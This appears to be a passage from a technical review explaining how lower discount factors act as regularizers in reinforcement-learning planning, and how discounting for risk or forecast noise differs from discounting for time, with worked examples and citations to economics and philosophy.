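Theorem 2 also assumes that the rewards are known. If the agent has to learn them as well, counting policies no longer works, because every policy is optimal for some set of rewards at any discount factor. Jiang and colleagues therefore proved a third theorem that uses Rademacher complexity instead. This measures how closely the values under some policy can match plus and minus signs assigned to the observations by coin toss. A set of policies that can match random signs can also fit chance patterns in the data. The measure rose with the discount factor across 10,000 random environments, but Jiang and colleagues had no proof that it always does.

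### Overfitting to the model

Jiang and colleagues compare the effect to overfitting in statistics. Suppose ten noisy measurements roughly follow a straight line. A complicated curve can pass through all ten points, but it follows the noise as well as the trend, so it predicts an eleventh measurement worse than a straight line does. With thousands of measurements, the noise averages out, so a more flexible curve does less harm or may reveal real detail.

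Certainty-equivalence planning selects the policy that does best in the model estimated from observed transitions, much as a fitting procedure selects the curve closest to the measured points. A lower discount factor leaves fewer possibly optimal policies to select from. When Jiang and colleagues raised the discount factor used for planning in their random environments, the chosen policies kept doing better in the estimated model, but in the real environment they did better only up to a point and then got worse.

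By this account, the discount factor is not special, and other ways of restricting the choice of policies should work too. Arumugam and colleagues proved a general version, in which the loss for any restricted set of policies is at most the sum of two parts. The first is how far the best policy in the set falls short of the best policy overall. The second is twice the model's largest error in the value of any policy in the set. Adding policies can only reduce the first part and increase the second.

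They tried two other restrictions. In one, the planner had to choose among policies that take a random action some of the time, which makes it harder to tailor a policy to errors in the model. The results closely resembled those for a lower discount factor, and the best amount of randomness fell as the amount of data increased. Arumugam and colleagues suggest that random actions may shorten the effective horizon because they make later states less predictable. Their formulas fit this idea. At a true discount factor of 0.99, their bound on the loss from acting at random 10 percent of the time is about 92, close to the value of about 91 that the first term of Theorem 2 gives for a planning factor 10 percent below the true one.

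The other restriction was on the size of the policy, which Arumugam and colleagues tested in Lunar Lander, a simulated game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft gently. They trained a neural network to predict the game, then used it to train policy networks with between 1 and 2,000 units in their hidden layer. Larger policy networks did better in the learned model, but in the game itself performance declined beyond about 250 units. This supports the overfitting account without any change in horizon, though only in one task.

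Just as a straight line is a sensible restriction if the trend is nearly straight, a lower discount factor is sensible if the best policy doesn't require much patience. If the best policy does require much patience, as when Wait is rewarded 80 percent of the time, a lower discount factor rules out the policy that the agent needs.

### Why the best-looking plan tends to disappoint

A planner tends to choose policies that its model overestimates, which is an instance of the optimizer's curse. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The optimizer's curse* that the chosen option can be expected to fall short of its estimate even if every estimate is right on average.

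The two-option problem shows how this happens. If Wait pays 40 percent of the time and the agent plans with a discount factor of 0.95, Wait is worth 0.72, and the agent's estimates of that value also average 0.72 over all possible data. But the agent chooses Wait only after two or three successes, when the estimate is 1.20 or 1.81. On average, including the times it chooses Safe, the agent expects 1.11 from its choice and receives 0.90.

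An agent can be disappointed by the result of a choice without having chosen badly, as the statistician Andrew Gelman stresses in a blog post, *The optimizer's curse* (2026). Suppose three options are worth zero, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate will average 0.85, so the agent will be disappointed, but it loses nothing by its choice because the options are equally good. In a correction to their paper, Smith and Winkler confirmed that the expected disappointment shrinks as the true values of the options move apart. A planner loses reward only if the options differ in true value and the errors are large enough to reverse their order.

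Planning over many steps repeats the selection. Gelman describes a decision tree in which an analyst picks the option with the higher estimated payoff at each decision point, then uses those estimates to value the whole tree, which makes the total too high. A planner does much the same in every state of its model, and each state's value is used to calculate the values of the states that lead to it. With a longer horizon, more of these inflated estimates affect the agent's current choice.

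Smith and Winkler, and Gelman in an earlier paper on decision trees, address the bias with hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which moves each estimate towards the typical value for similar options, and moves it further when the estimate rests on little data. A lower discount factor instead reduces payoffs according to their delay, so it lowers the estimated value of Wait by the same proportion whether the agent has seen Wait tried three times or three thousand.

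## What a lower discount factor assumes, and when it must fail

Planning with a lower discount factor amounts to holding a fixed belief about the environment, so it makes the same correction however much data the agent has.

### The belief behind a lower discount factor

Rathnam, Parbhoo and colleagues (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Discount Regularization*, worked out what that belief is. Suppose an agent plans with a factor γ_p that is lower than the true factor γ. It chooses the same policy as an agent that plans with the true factor in an altered model. At most steps of the altered model, the next state follows the estimated probabilities. But with probability ε, the next state comes from one fixed distribution, whatever the current state is and whatever the agent does. This probability is

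$$\varepsilon = \frac{\gamma-\gamma_p}{\gamma}$$

Lowering the factor from 0.99 to 0.6 makes ε 0.39/0.99, or about 39 percent. In the painting example, the homeowner would plan as if, on about two nights in five, the next day's situation, including how much of the wall is finished, were drawn at random.

The proof, which Rathnam, Parbhoo and colleagues (2024) extend in *Rethinking Discount Regularization* to agents without a world model, is short. Let Q(s,a) be the return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards, and let V(s′) be the value of the best action in the next state s′. The estimated transition probabilities are T, and the fixed distribution is v. In the altered model,

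$$Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma(1-\varepsilon)\sum_{s'} T(s'|s,a)\,V(s') + \gamma\varepsilon\sum_{s'} v(s')\,V(s')$$

The last term is the average value of a state drawn from v. Because v is the same for every state and action, this term is a constant and acts like a fixed bonus at every step. The bonus raises the value of every policy equally, so it cannot change which one is best. Without it, the equation describes planning in the original model with a discount factor of γ(1 − ε), which is γ_p. The two agents therefore predict different returns but take the same actions.

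Rathnam, Murphy and Doshi-Velez (2021), in *Comparison and Unification of Three Regularization Methods in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, had proved this when v makes all states equally likely. The later theorem holds for any v. The agent would choose the same policy whether the fixed distribution always led to the best state or always to the worst, so a low planning factor is not a form of pessimism. The proof also works when v is all zeros, which gives the familiar interpretation of discounting as a chance that the process ends.

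The agent plans as if its actions make less difference than the data suggest. Suppose one action is estimated to make a good state 50 percentage points more likely than another. An agent that plans with a discount factor of 0.6 instead of 0.99 behaves as if the difference were 30 points. The effect shrinks by another 39 percent at each later step, so after five steps 8 percent of the estimated difference is left.

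A lower discount factor always corrects in the same direction, by treating the agent's actions as if they mattered less than the model predicts. An agent that was simply unsure of its model would also allow for the possibility that its actions matter more. If two orders for scaffolding have led to one delivery, the true delivery rate may be 80 percent or 20 percent. With a lower discount factor, the agent plans as if the scaffolding were nearly as likely to arrive without an order.

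The assumption behind a lower discount factor is nearly true for a website whose recommendations barely affect later visits, but it is badly wrong in a maze, where going left and going right reliably lead to different places.

Other ways of restricting a planner imply other beliefs about the environment. In Arumugam and colleagues' method, the planner chooses among policies that sometimes act at random. If rewards depend only on the state, this is also equivalent to planning with an altered model. Rathnam and colleagues show that this model sometimes draws the next state from the average of the distributions for all actions available in the current state. The agent's choice of action then matters less, but its current position still counts in full. An agent walking along a cliff would plan as if it might slip, and so keep further from the edge. With a lower discount factor, it would plan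 as if it might end up anywhere, however close to the edge it walks.

### Ten observations and a thousand

Statisticians often express a prior belief about probabilities as a number of imaginary observations, which they add to the real ones. Suppose an action has led to state B in 7 of 10 tries, in an environment with ten states. Adding 10 imaginary observations, one for each state, lowers the estimated probability of B from 0.7 to 8/20, or 0.4. If the action had led to B in 700 of 1,000 tries, the same 10 imaginary observations would lower the estimate only to about 0.69. A prior's influence should shrink like this as data accumulate, because the agent needs it less.

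A lower discount factor doesn't work this way, because it gives the fixed distribution the same weight ε for every state and action. For an action with n real observations in some state, Rathnam and colleagues calculated how many imaginary observations would produce that weight:

$$\frac{\gamma-\gamma_p}{\gamma_p}\,n$$

The number grows in proportion to n. For a true discount factor of 0.99, the formula gives:

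| Planning factor | Weight on the fixed distribution | Imaginary observations for an action seen 10 times | Imaginary observations for an action seen 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 4% | 0.4 | 42 |
| 0.9 | 9% | 1 | 100 |
| 0.8 | 19% | 2.4 | 238 |
| 0.6 | 39% | 6.5 | 650 |

In the last row, if the fixed distribution makes all ten states equally likely, the probability of B falls from 0.7 to 0.46 in both cases. After 10 tries, this is a strong but defensible correction. After 1,000, the estimate is already accurate to within a few percentage points, yet the agent plans as if 650 further tries had shown the action to have no effect. Measured in imaginary observations, the correction is largest for the parts of the model with the most data.

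Choosing the planning factor to suit the amount of data solves part of this problem. If the agent has about the same amount of data on every action in every state, the imaginary observations are spread evenly, and a designer can raise the factor as data accumulate. Theorem 2 of Jiang and colleagues assumes equal numbers of observations, so the problem cannot arise there. But the same factor applies to the whole model, so if the data are uneven, no single value suits both an action seen 10 times and one seen 1,000 times.

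Data are often uneven. Hospital records, for example, contain many cases of the standard treatment and few of the alternatives. Rathnam and colleagues cite medicine, mobile health and education as fields where researchers plan with a reduced discount factor, or a factor of zero, because data are scarce.

### Setting the correction separately for each action

As a remedy, Rathnam and colleagues set the weight on the fixed distribution separately for each action in each state. They take a fixed distribution in which all N states are equally likely and choose the weight that minimises the expected squared error of the estimated transition probabilities. A higher weight reduces the error from having few observations but pulls the estimate further from the truth. If p_k is the true probability of moving to state k, the best weight is

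$$\varepsilon^* = \frac{K}{K+n}, \qquad K = \frac{\sum_k p_k(1-p_k)}{\sum_k (1/N-p_k)^2}$$

K, the number of imaginary observations, does not grow with n. In an environment with ten states, if an action leads to B 70 percent of the time and to C otherwise, K is about 0.9. The weight is then 8 percent after 10 observations and less than 0.1 percent after 1,000.

The formula requires the true probabilities, which the agent doesn't know, so the agent uses its estimates instead. This can fail when it has very little data. Suppose again that an action leads to B or C with equal probability, and the agent has tried it only twice. With the true probabilities, the formula gives a weight of 38 percent. But if both tries led to the same state, the estimated K is zero and the agent makes no correction. Rathnam and colleagues acknowledge the general difficulty, but report that in their simulations the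 method still lost less reward than a single setting for the whole model.

They also point out that a low average error in the probabilities does not guarantee a good policy. If the best plan is to swim upriver towards a large reward, overestimating the chance of progress does no harm because it only makes that plan look better, but a smaller underestimate can make the agent give up.

This remedy is no longer equivalent to changing the discount factor, even if each action has its own factor. The proof of equivalence requires the bonus from the fixed distribution to be the same everywhere. If the weight varies, some actions receive a larger bonus than others, so the choice of distribution matters. The advantage is that a designer can build knowledge of the environment into the distribution, such as that a robot's next position is probably close to its current one.

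### The same effect without a world model

Some agents learn the values of states directly from experience, without building a world model. In temporal-difference learning, the agent moves from state s to state s′, receives a reward r, and adjusts its estimate V(s) towards r + γV(s′), where γ is the discount factor. Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020) showed in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning* that lowering γ in this update has the same effect as adding a penalty on large value estimates.

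Suppose the agent keeps the true factor γ but pays a penalty of λV(s)² at each update, where λ = (γ − γ_p)/(2γ_p). The penalty pulls the estimate towards zero by an amount proportional to 2λV(s). If the designer also multiplies all rewards by γ/γ_p and the size of each adjustment by γ_p/γ, the adjustment is proportional to

$$\frac{\gamma_p}{\gamma}\left[\frac{\gamma}{\gamma_p}\,r + \gamma V(s') - V(s) - \frac{\gamma-\gamma_p}{\gamma_p}V(s)\right] = r + \gamma_p V(s') - V(s)$$

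The right-hand side is the ordinary adjustment with the lower discount factor, so both agents learn exactly the same values. When the factor is reduced from 0.99 to 0.6, λ is about 0.33.

The penalty keeps the agent from acting on a few extreme estimates that may be due to chance. But it applies each time the agent uses an observation, so a state with 1,000 observations is penalized 100 times as much as a state with 10, and a state that never appears in the data is not penalized at all. The implied prior is therefore uneven even without a world model.

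Amit and colleagues predicted that lower discount factors would help less when the data are uneven, and they confirmed this in small grid worlds. The result doesn't prove that the uneven penalty is responsible, because a standard penalty that treats every state equally also helped less when the data were uneven.

### Failures that more data cannot fix

The implied prior's flaws concern how an agent uses limited data. A short horizon can also fail when the agent has a perfect model, for example when Wait yields a reward 80 percent of the time.

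Rathnam and colleagues show that a lower discount factor gives the same predicted return as a weighted average of truncated rollouts of every length, where each rollout uses the true discount factor and counts nothing after the cut-off. With a planning factor of 0.6 and a true factor of 0.99, one-step rollouts get 39 percent of the weight, two-step rollouts 24 percent, and three-step rollouts 14 percent. The predicted return falls furthest below the true return in states from which the agent will soon reach something valuable.

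*Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Nidadala and Guthi, 2026), a preprint by two independent researchers, gives three examples in which a short horizon leads to the wrong policy even with unlimited data. Offline reinforcement learning uses existing records without trying anything new, and many offline methods learn from short segments of those records.

In one of the examples, with specific numbers filled in, an agent makes ten choices in a row. Each time, a greedy action gives a reward of 1 and a patient action gives none. If the agent takes the greedy action even once, it receives a penalty of 50 on the eleventh step. The true discount factor is 1.

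An agent that plans ten steps ahead and ignores everything afterwards expects 10 from being greedy throughout and 0 from being patient, so it chooses greed and ends with −40. Planning again at every step doesn't help, because the penalty only falls within the ten steps after the agent has taken its first step. By then the agent can no longer avoid it, and its best option is to stay greedy. Adding an estimate of the value after the cut-off would help only if the estimate reflected the penalty.

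A low enough discount factor causes the same mistake. With an exact model, the agent is greedy at any planning factor below about 0.78. A penalty of 1,000 would lower that threshold to about 0.54, because discounting shrinks the penalty but doesn't remove it, whereas a plan that stops after ten steps leaves out the penalty whatever its size.

In the other two examples, the agent chooses once between left and right. After a long series of steps with no further choices, it receives a reward of 1 if it went left and 0 if it went right. In one version, the two paths produce identical observations. In the other, they pass through different states, but the learner represents them as the same. In both versions, the learner's data contains only segments that begin after the choice and end before the reward, so it cannot determine which choice was better, however many segments it has.

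These two failures depend on how the data were cropped. Complete records would contain both the choice and the reward, so the learner could compare the results. Short segments can also be enough. Jiang and colleagues built their models from single transitions, which a planner can chain into a plan of any length if the data cover every action in every state and the agent can tell the states apart. The greedy example is therefore more serious, because it fails even when no data are missing and the agent can tell the states apart.

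Nidadala and Guthi argue that a shorter horizon is safe only if at least one of three conditions holds: policies with different long-term returns produce visibly different segments, the shortened objective ranks policies in the same order as the true one, or the data and the representation preserve every distinction that matters to the decision. Meeting one condition is not always enough. In the greedy example, greedy and patient behavior look different in every segment, which meets the first condition, but the agent still chooses wrongly because its shortened objective ranks the policies in the wrong order.

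### When a short horizon costs little

The greedy example combines a large late loss with an action that nobody can undo. In other environments, a short horizon may cost little. For an exact model, the bound from *On Structural Properties of MDPs That Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, as Lefebvre and Durand restate it, limits the loss from planning at γ_p instead of γ to

$$\frac{d\,\kappa\,(\gamma-\gamma_p)}{(1-\gamma)\,(1-\gamma(1-d))}$$

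Here d is the largest share of probability that changing the action can shift, and κ is the largest difference in value between any two states under the policy that is optimal at the planning discount factor, with values calculated at that same factor. The table gives the bound for planning with a discount factor of 0.9 instead of 0.99 when rewards are between 0 and 1. In this case, κ is at most 10.

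| Probability that an action can shift | Values differ by at most 2 | Values differ by at most 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.6 | 8.2 |
| 1% | 9.0 | 45 |
| 10% | 16.5 | 83 |
| 100% | 18 | 90 |

Limiting the influence of actions lowers the bound much only if that influence becomes very small. Reducing it from 100 percent to 10 percent barely changes the bound, because over 100 steps even a 10 percent shift at each step can add up to an entirely different future. The bound halves only when the influence falls to about 1 percent, or 1 divided by the true effective horizon.

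The bound is proportional to the difference in value between states, so a smaller difference lowers the bound at any level of influence. One way to keep the difference small is to make mistakes easy to reverse. If an agent can get from any state to any other within three steps, the values of two states can differ by at most three times the maximum reward, because an agent in the worse state can move to the better one and lose at most three steps of reward on the way. A homeowner who misses one dry day can usually paint on the next. An agent that has triggered the penalty in the greedy example can't return to its earlier state, and even an exact model of the penalty doesn't protect it if its planning factor is too low.

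A short horizon can also produce the same policy as a long one. Lefebvre and Durand use an earlier result that every environment with finitely many states and actions has a threshold, the Blackwell discount factor, above which the best policy no longer changes. With an exact model, an agent can plan at any factor above this threshold without loss. In the greedy example with a penalty of 50, the threshold is about 0.78, so an agent with a true factor of 1 could plan at 0.8 and still choose the patient policy. But computing the threshold requires knowing the environment, including the late penalties that a short plan might miss.

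Lefebvre and Durand also examined agents that can't fully observe their state. An agent that can't tell two states apart has less control over what it will observe next, so it tends to lose less by planning over a short horizon. In their simulations, the threshold usually fell as they merged more states into the same observation. When every state looked the same, an agent that ignored the future did as well as any other. But the comparison is with the best policy available to an agent that sees equally little. Such an agent loses little with a short horizon because a longer plan would barely help it, even if its actions have large delayed effects.

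## Discounting for uncertainty and discounting for time

A person may give a later benefit less weight simply because it comes later, which economists call pure time preference. But someone with no such preference can make the same choices, either because the benefit may never arrive or because she can't tell how large it will be. A real chance that later rewards will disappear is a fact about the environment, so it belongs in the true discount factor. Doubt about a forecast doesn't change what later rewards are worth, so at most it is a reason to lower the planning discount factor.

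### A known risk

*A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders* gives the examples of an animal that may lose stored food to a rival and a lender who may lose money when a debtor defaults. Suppose the animal has a 5 percent chance of losing its food each year. The food then survives t years with a probability of 0.95^t, so food worth 100 now is worth 95 on average if the animal has to wait a year, and about 60 if it has to wait ten. A yearly discount factor of 0.95 gives the same weights, even though the animal doesn't care when it eats.

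The chance per unit of time that an event ends or cancels all later rewards is the hazard rate, λ. If time runs continuously, the probability of survival S(t) falls at the rate λS(t), so

$$S(t) = e^{-\lambda t}$$

A known, constant hazard rate thus produces exponential discounting without any pure time preference.

### A risk of unknown size

The weights look different if the agent doesn't know the hazard rate, as the evolutionary theorist Sozou (1998), in *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates*, showed. Suppose the agent's beliefs about λ follow an exponential distribution with mean k, so that low rates are the most likely and higher ones become steadily less likely. The average probability of survival is then

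$$\int_0^\infty \frac{1}{k}e^{-\lambda/k}\,e^{-\lambda t}\,d\lambda = \frac{1}{1+kt}$$

This is a hyperbolic discount function, which falls quickly at first and then more and more slowly. The table compares a known hazard rate of 5 percent a year with an unknown rate that averages 5 percent.

| Years | Weight if the rate is known | Weight if the rate is unknown | Expected hazard rate after surviving this long |
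|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 4.8% |
| 10 | 0.61 | 0.67 | 3.3% |
| 50 | 0.08 | 0.29 | 1.4% |
| 100 | 0.007 | 0.17 | 0.8% |

After one year the two weights are almost equal, but after 100 years the second is about 25 times the first. A reward in 100 years matters only if it survives that long, and it probably survives only if the hazard rate was low all along.

People and animals often discount hyperbolically in experiments, and Sozou proposed uncertain hazards as an explanation. *A hyperbolic decay of subjective probability of obtaining delayed rewards* splits his proposal into two assumptions. One is that people's estimate of the chance of receiving a reward falls hyperbolically with the delay. The other is that they value the reward at its size times that chance, with no further reduction for a dislike of waiting.

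Sozou's formula does not explain why people change their minds as rewards come closer. With k at 0.05, an agent prefers 100 now to 140 in ten years, which it values at 93. If both rewards move thirty years further away, it prefers the larger one, which it values at 47, to the smaller, which it values at 40. Many people who make that second choice switch to the smaller reward once it is available immediately. The agent would still choose the larger one, because after thirty years without a loss its estimate of the hazard rate has fallen to 2 percent and it values the later reward at 117. According to *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (2019), Dasgupta and Maskin showed in 2005 that uncertainty about when rewards arrive can produce both the hyperbolic curve and the change of mind.

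That 2019 paper brings Sozou's idea into reinforcement learning. Standard methods apply the same discount factor at every step, but in hyperbolic discounting the factor changes with delay. Because Sozou's integral is an average of exponential functions, the hyperbolic value of a fixed policy is an average of ordinary values calculated at many different discount factors. The paper's method learns the value of the same rewards over several horizons at once.

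### Interest rates that nobody knows

In *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate*, the economist Weitzman (1998) applied similar mathematics to a different kind of rate, the one governments use to discount the benefits of long projects. That rate is the return they could earn on other investments, and nobody knows what it will be a century from now. Weitzman imagined one future with extraordinary technological progress and another with crowding, pollution and disappointingly slow growth, which would imply very different rates.

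Suppose the rate will be either 1 percent or 7 percent forever, with equal odds. A payment of $1,000 in 100 years is worth $368 today at 1 percent and 91 cents at 7 percent, so its expected value is $184. Discounting at the average rate of 4 percent would give only $18. The single rate that gives $184 is about 1.7 percent a year, and it keeps falling with distance:

| Years until payment | Expected value of $1,000 | Equivalent rate per year |
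|---|---|---|
| 1 | $961 | 3.96% |
| 10 | $701 | 3.56% |
| 100 | $184 | 1.69% |
| 400 | $9 | 1.17% |

Weitzman's point is that one should average the discount factors, not the rates. In his proof, the rate that applies at time t is a weighted average of the possible rates r_j:

$$R(t) = \frac{\sum_j p_j\,e^{-r_j t}\,r_j}{\sum_j p_j\,e^{-r_j t}}$$

where p_j is the probability of rate r_j. The weight on each rate shrinks faster the higher the rate is, so in the end only the lowest one counts. In the example, the 7 percent case starts with half the weight and has about a quarter of 1 percent of it after a century.

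The effect depends on the uncertainty persisting from year to year. If the rate were drawn at random each year, either 1 percent or 7 percent, high and low years would mostly cancel out, and the equivalent rate would stay at 3.96 percent no matter how distant the payment. *Discounting the Distant Future* (2000) states this condition explicitly and uses two centuries of US interest rates to estimate the size of the effect.

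Sozou's and Weitzman's results imply that an agent that doesn't know the rate should give the distant future more weight than an agent that knows the rate is exactly the average. More doubt about the future is therefore not always a reason to look less far ahead.

### Patient agents with noisy forecasts

In *Myopia and Discounting*, the economists Gabaix and Laibson (2022) model an agent that has no time preference and whose later rewards are not at risk. The agent only has trouble predicting what those rewards will be worth.

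Before making a forecast, the agent believes that events of a certain kind have an average value μ, with a variance of σ_u². It then imagines a particular event t periods ahead and arrives at a forecast s, which equals the true value u plus random noise. The noise has a variance of σ_ε²(t), which grows with distance. If both distributions are normal, the best estimate of u is the value that minimises

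$$\frac{(u-\mu)^2}{\sigma_u^2} + \frac{(u-s)^2}{\sigma_\varepsilon^2(t)}$$

The first term penalises distance from the typical value and the second penalises distance from the forecast. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\hat{u} = \mu + D(t)\,(s-\mu), \qquad D(t) = \frac{1}{1+\sigma_\varepsilon^2(t)/\sigma_u^2}$$

The agent adjusts a noisier forecast further towards the typical value, as in Smith and Winkler's remedy for the optimizer's curse. If the typical value is zero, the estimate is D(t) times the forecast. The agent then acts as if it discounted the future, which Gabaix and Laibson call as-if discounting. If the variance of the noise also grows in proportion to t, then D(t) = 1/(1 + αt), where α is the variance added per period divided by σ_u². This is the same formula as Sozou's, although here the rewards are certain to arrive.

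This model produces exponential discounting only if the variance of the noise grows exponentially, which Gabaix and Laibson consider a heroic assumption. The assumption is more plausible for a world model of an unstable system, where errors do grow exponentially. If errors grow by 5 percent per step, their variance grows by about 10 percent per step. Noise whose variance grows at this rate can produce the same weights as a discount factor of about 0.91, at least until the errors are too large to grow further.

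The typical value need not be zero. Gabaix and Laibson give an example where it is 1 and α is 0.1. An event whose true value is −1 then looks, on average, worth 0 from ten periods away and 0.82 from a hundred. Ordinary discounting would shrink this harm towards zero but never turn it into a benefit. An event worth 0.5 looks better the further away it is, whereas discounting would make it look worse.

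Noisy forecasts can also make a patient agent look careless. In another of Gabaix and Laibson's examples, a driver sees a distant pothole. Swerving would do 2 units of harm and hitting the pothole would do 4, but hitting most potholes does only about 1, and she can't see this one well. With the variances they assume, she estimates the harm of hitting it at 1.3 on average, so she drives on. An observer who can see the pothole's depth might conclude that she cares little about the future. In the same way, a researcher who assumes that people know the value of later rewards will mistake D(t) for their time preference.

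A distinctive prediction of this account is that better forecasts should make people more patient. Gabaix and Laibson cite several findings that fit. Monkeys behaved as if they discounted rewards by 10 percent per second in an abstract computer task, but discounted very little when the task resembled foraging. Older workers were less likely to retire early after learning how much a delay would increase their Social Security payments. These findings don't rule out time preference, which Gabaix and Laibson say can exist alongside discounting for uncertainty.

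### Impatience without delay

Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2024), in *Complexity and Time*, tested whether hyperbolic discounting can appear without a delay. They asked 500 people to value both delayed payments, such as $50 in 12 months, and immediate payments that required similar arithmetic, such as $50 shrunk 12 times by 4 percent each time. The immediate payments have a correct value, about $31 in this example, that doesn't depend on time preference.

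The hyperbolic pattern appeared anyway. People valued payments too low after a few rounds of shrinking and too high after many. For delayed payments, the yearly discount rate implied by their answers fell by 5.6 percentage points with each additional year. For shrunken payments, it fell by 4.8 points, or 86 percent as much. The correlation between the same person's answers to matching questions about delayed and shrunken payments was 0.34.

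In another experiment, Enke and colleagues asked people how sure they were of their answers and repeated some of the questions. Among answers that were both confident and consistent, the decline in impatience was only a tenth as strong as among the rest. Enke and colleagues conclude that errors in valuation account for at least 90 percent of the decline. This estimate applies to the shape of the discount curve, not to how impatient people are overall. The delayed payments in these two experiments were hypothetical, but unsure and inconsistent people again showed the stronger decline when the rewards were real food vouchers.

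Enke and Graeber (2021) found that people who were nervous about making mistakes were twice as likely to follow expert advice to be more patient. This suggests that they were willing to correct part of their impatience.

The experiments support the idea that noise can look like impatience, but the noise came from errors in arithmetic. Enke and colleagues told participants to treat the delayed payments as certain, so participants had nothing to forecast. The errors made people too impatient over short intervals and too patient over long ones. Moving every answer towards an intermediate amount would produce both effects, so the results fit the shrinkage formula better than a simple tendency to neglect the future.

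### Parfit's objection

The philosopher Derek Parfit argued in *Energy Policy and the Further Future* (1983) that people who discount the future because it is uncertain should discount for the uncertainty directly, rather than for time. He repeated the argument in Appendix F of his book *Reasons and Persons* and in a 1992 article with Tyler Cowen.

Parfit agrees that predictions about the further future are often less likely to be correct, but he does not think a correct prediction deserves less weight because it concerns the further future. His example is deaths from escaped radiation. At a discount rate of 5 percent a year, compounded annually, one death next year counts as much as about 280 million deaths in 400 years. (Parfit writes of more than a billion.) Someone might believe that people will have found a remedy by then, so an escape would be far less likely to kill anyone. That would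 be a good reason to worry less, but it is a claim about probability, and evidence could show it to be wrong.

He objects to using a discount rate for this purpose for two reasons. First, it misstates what people believe by treating remote harms as less important when they are only less likely. Second, and more seriously in his view, probability does not fall by a fixed percentage each year, and for many predictions it rises. A homeowner can't tell whether a bare wooden wall will rot within three years, but she can be almost sure it will rot within fifty. A 5 percent discount rate would give that nearly certain damage less than a tenth of its weight.

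*Principled Utility Discounting Under Risk* (Mintz-Woo, 2019) defends discounting for a limited class of events. The event must come from outside the decision-maker's model, so that its probability doesn't depend on the decision, and everything after it must have the same value whichever option the decision-maker chose. The main example is human extinction from a cause unrelated to the policy in question.

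The proof is short. Suppose such an event has a probability of h per year, and options A and B would otherwise give rewards u_A(t) and u_B(t). Whatever follows the event adds the same amount to the expected value of both options, so it cancels out when one is subtracted from the other:

$$V_A - V_B = \sum_t (1-h)^t\,[u_A(t)-u_B(t)]$$

What remains is ordinary discounting with a factor of 1 − h.

In reply to Parfit's first objection, Mintz-Woo compares the discount to the value of a bet. If a coin pays £10 for heads and nothing for tails, the bet is worth £5, even though the prize for heads is still £10. The philosopher John Broome would still prefer to list every scenario with its probability and value. Mintz-Woo accepts that this would give the same answer, but it would require putting a value on human extinction. The discount makes this unnecessary because that value is the same for every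 policy.

His conditions also limit when the defence applies. A plague unrelated to climate policy does not meet them, because it does more harm if earlier policies led to a larger population, and so its consequences depend on the decision. Discounting also goes wrong if the agent can change the hazard itself. Suppose an agent earns 1 a year until a disaster that has a 5 percent chance of happening each year. Lowering that chance to 4 percent would raise its expected total from 20 to 25, but a planner that represents the risk only as a fixed discount factor of 0.95 would assign no value to the reduction.

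### Cancelled rewards and blurred forecasts

Forecast errors don't meet Mintz-Woo's conditions, because they leave the later rewards in place. Even if a homeowner can't predict how her wall will look in ten years, her decision today affects it just as much.

Suppose priming the wood before painting would cost her $500. On houses like hers, skipping the primer leads to repairs after ten years that cost $2,000 on average, with a standard deviation of $500. A contractor looks at her wall and predicts repairs of only $800, but such predictions have a standard error of $1,500. D is therefore 0.1, so her best estimate is 2,000 + 0.1 × (800 − 2,000), or $1,880, and she should buy the primer. If she instead discounted the contractor's figure by multiplying it by 0.1, she would estimate the damage at $80 and skip the primer.

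Suppose there is also a 90 percent chance that the city will demolish the house within ten years, before any repairs, whatever she does. The expected cost of skipping the primer is then a tenth of $1,880, or $188, and she is right to skip it. The weight is 0.1 in both cases, but a hazard moves the expected difference between the options towards zero, while a noisy forecast moves it towards the difference she expected before seeing the forecast.

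Discounting is therefore the right response to a noisy forecast only if the agent expected, before seeing the forecast, that its options would not differ later. That expectation is sometimes reasonable. If a buyer has no reason to think one of two brands of paint is better, and a doubtful forecast favours one of them, she should give that forecast little weight. But the right weight depends on how noisy the forecast is, not directly on how far ahead it extends. If she has a very accurate forecast for year fifty and a poor one for year two, she should give more weight to the first, as Parfit's objection implies.

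Unlike a hazard outside the agent's control, noise also gives the agent a reason to find out more. A clear look at the pothole before deciding whether to swerve would be worth up to 0.13 to the driver on average, because she would sometimes discover that it is deep. A planner that only discounts the damage doesn't account for the value of this information.

Using a lower discount factor for planning amounts to believing that the next state sometimes doesn't depend on the action, so the agent makes every choice partly on the assumption that its action will make no difference later. This assumption does the most harm when the agent knows the usual direction of a delayed effect but can't predict its size, as with the primer.

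## Simulations in small problems

Jiang and colleagues tested their theory by measuring the planning loss in 1,000 randomly generated environments. On average, the best planning factor was far below the true one.

### Random environments

Each environment had ten states and two actions. Each action in each state could lead to five states, with random probabilities, and had an average reward drawn at random between 0 and 1. The true discount factor was 0.99. The agent learned its model from 5, 10, 20 or 50 trajectories of ten random actions each, which gave an average of 2.5 to 25 observations of each action in each state. For every environment and amount of data, Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 data sets and tried planning factors from 0 to 0.99.

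In a typical environment, the loss was a U-shaped function of the planning factor. More data lowered the curve and moved its minimum toward larger factors. Across all environments, the best factor averaged between about 0.4 and 0.65 and rose with the amount of data. These factors give effective horizons of only two or three steps, compared with a true horizon of 100. Arumugam and colleagues repeated the experiment on environments of the same kind and found the same pattern.

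The averages are a poor guide to which discount factor to use, because several factors can produce the same policy and Jiang and colleagues broke such ties at random. If all eleven factors they tried had tied every time, the average pick would have been 0.5. Tie-breaking doesn't affect the U-shaped curve.

Such short plans can do well because actions in these environments have little lasting effect. Whatever the agent does first, two steps later it could be in almost any of the ten states.

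### Choosing the factor by cross-validation

An agent can't plot this curve, because that requires knowing the true environment. Jiang and colleagues therefore tested cross-validation, a standard statistical method for choosing settings. They split the recorded transitions into three parts, built a model from two of them and computed a policy for each candidate factor. They built a second model from the remaining part and used it to score each policy at the true factor of 0.99. They repeated this with each part held out in turn and chose the factor with the highest average score.

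Over 10,000 random environments, this method came close to the best fixed discount factor at every amount of data. No single fixed factor did as well across all amounts. A factor of 0.99 performed poorly when data were scarce, and a factor of 0.3 performed poorly when data were plentiful.

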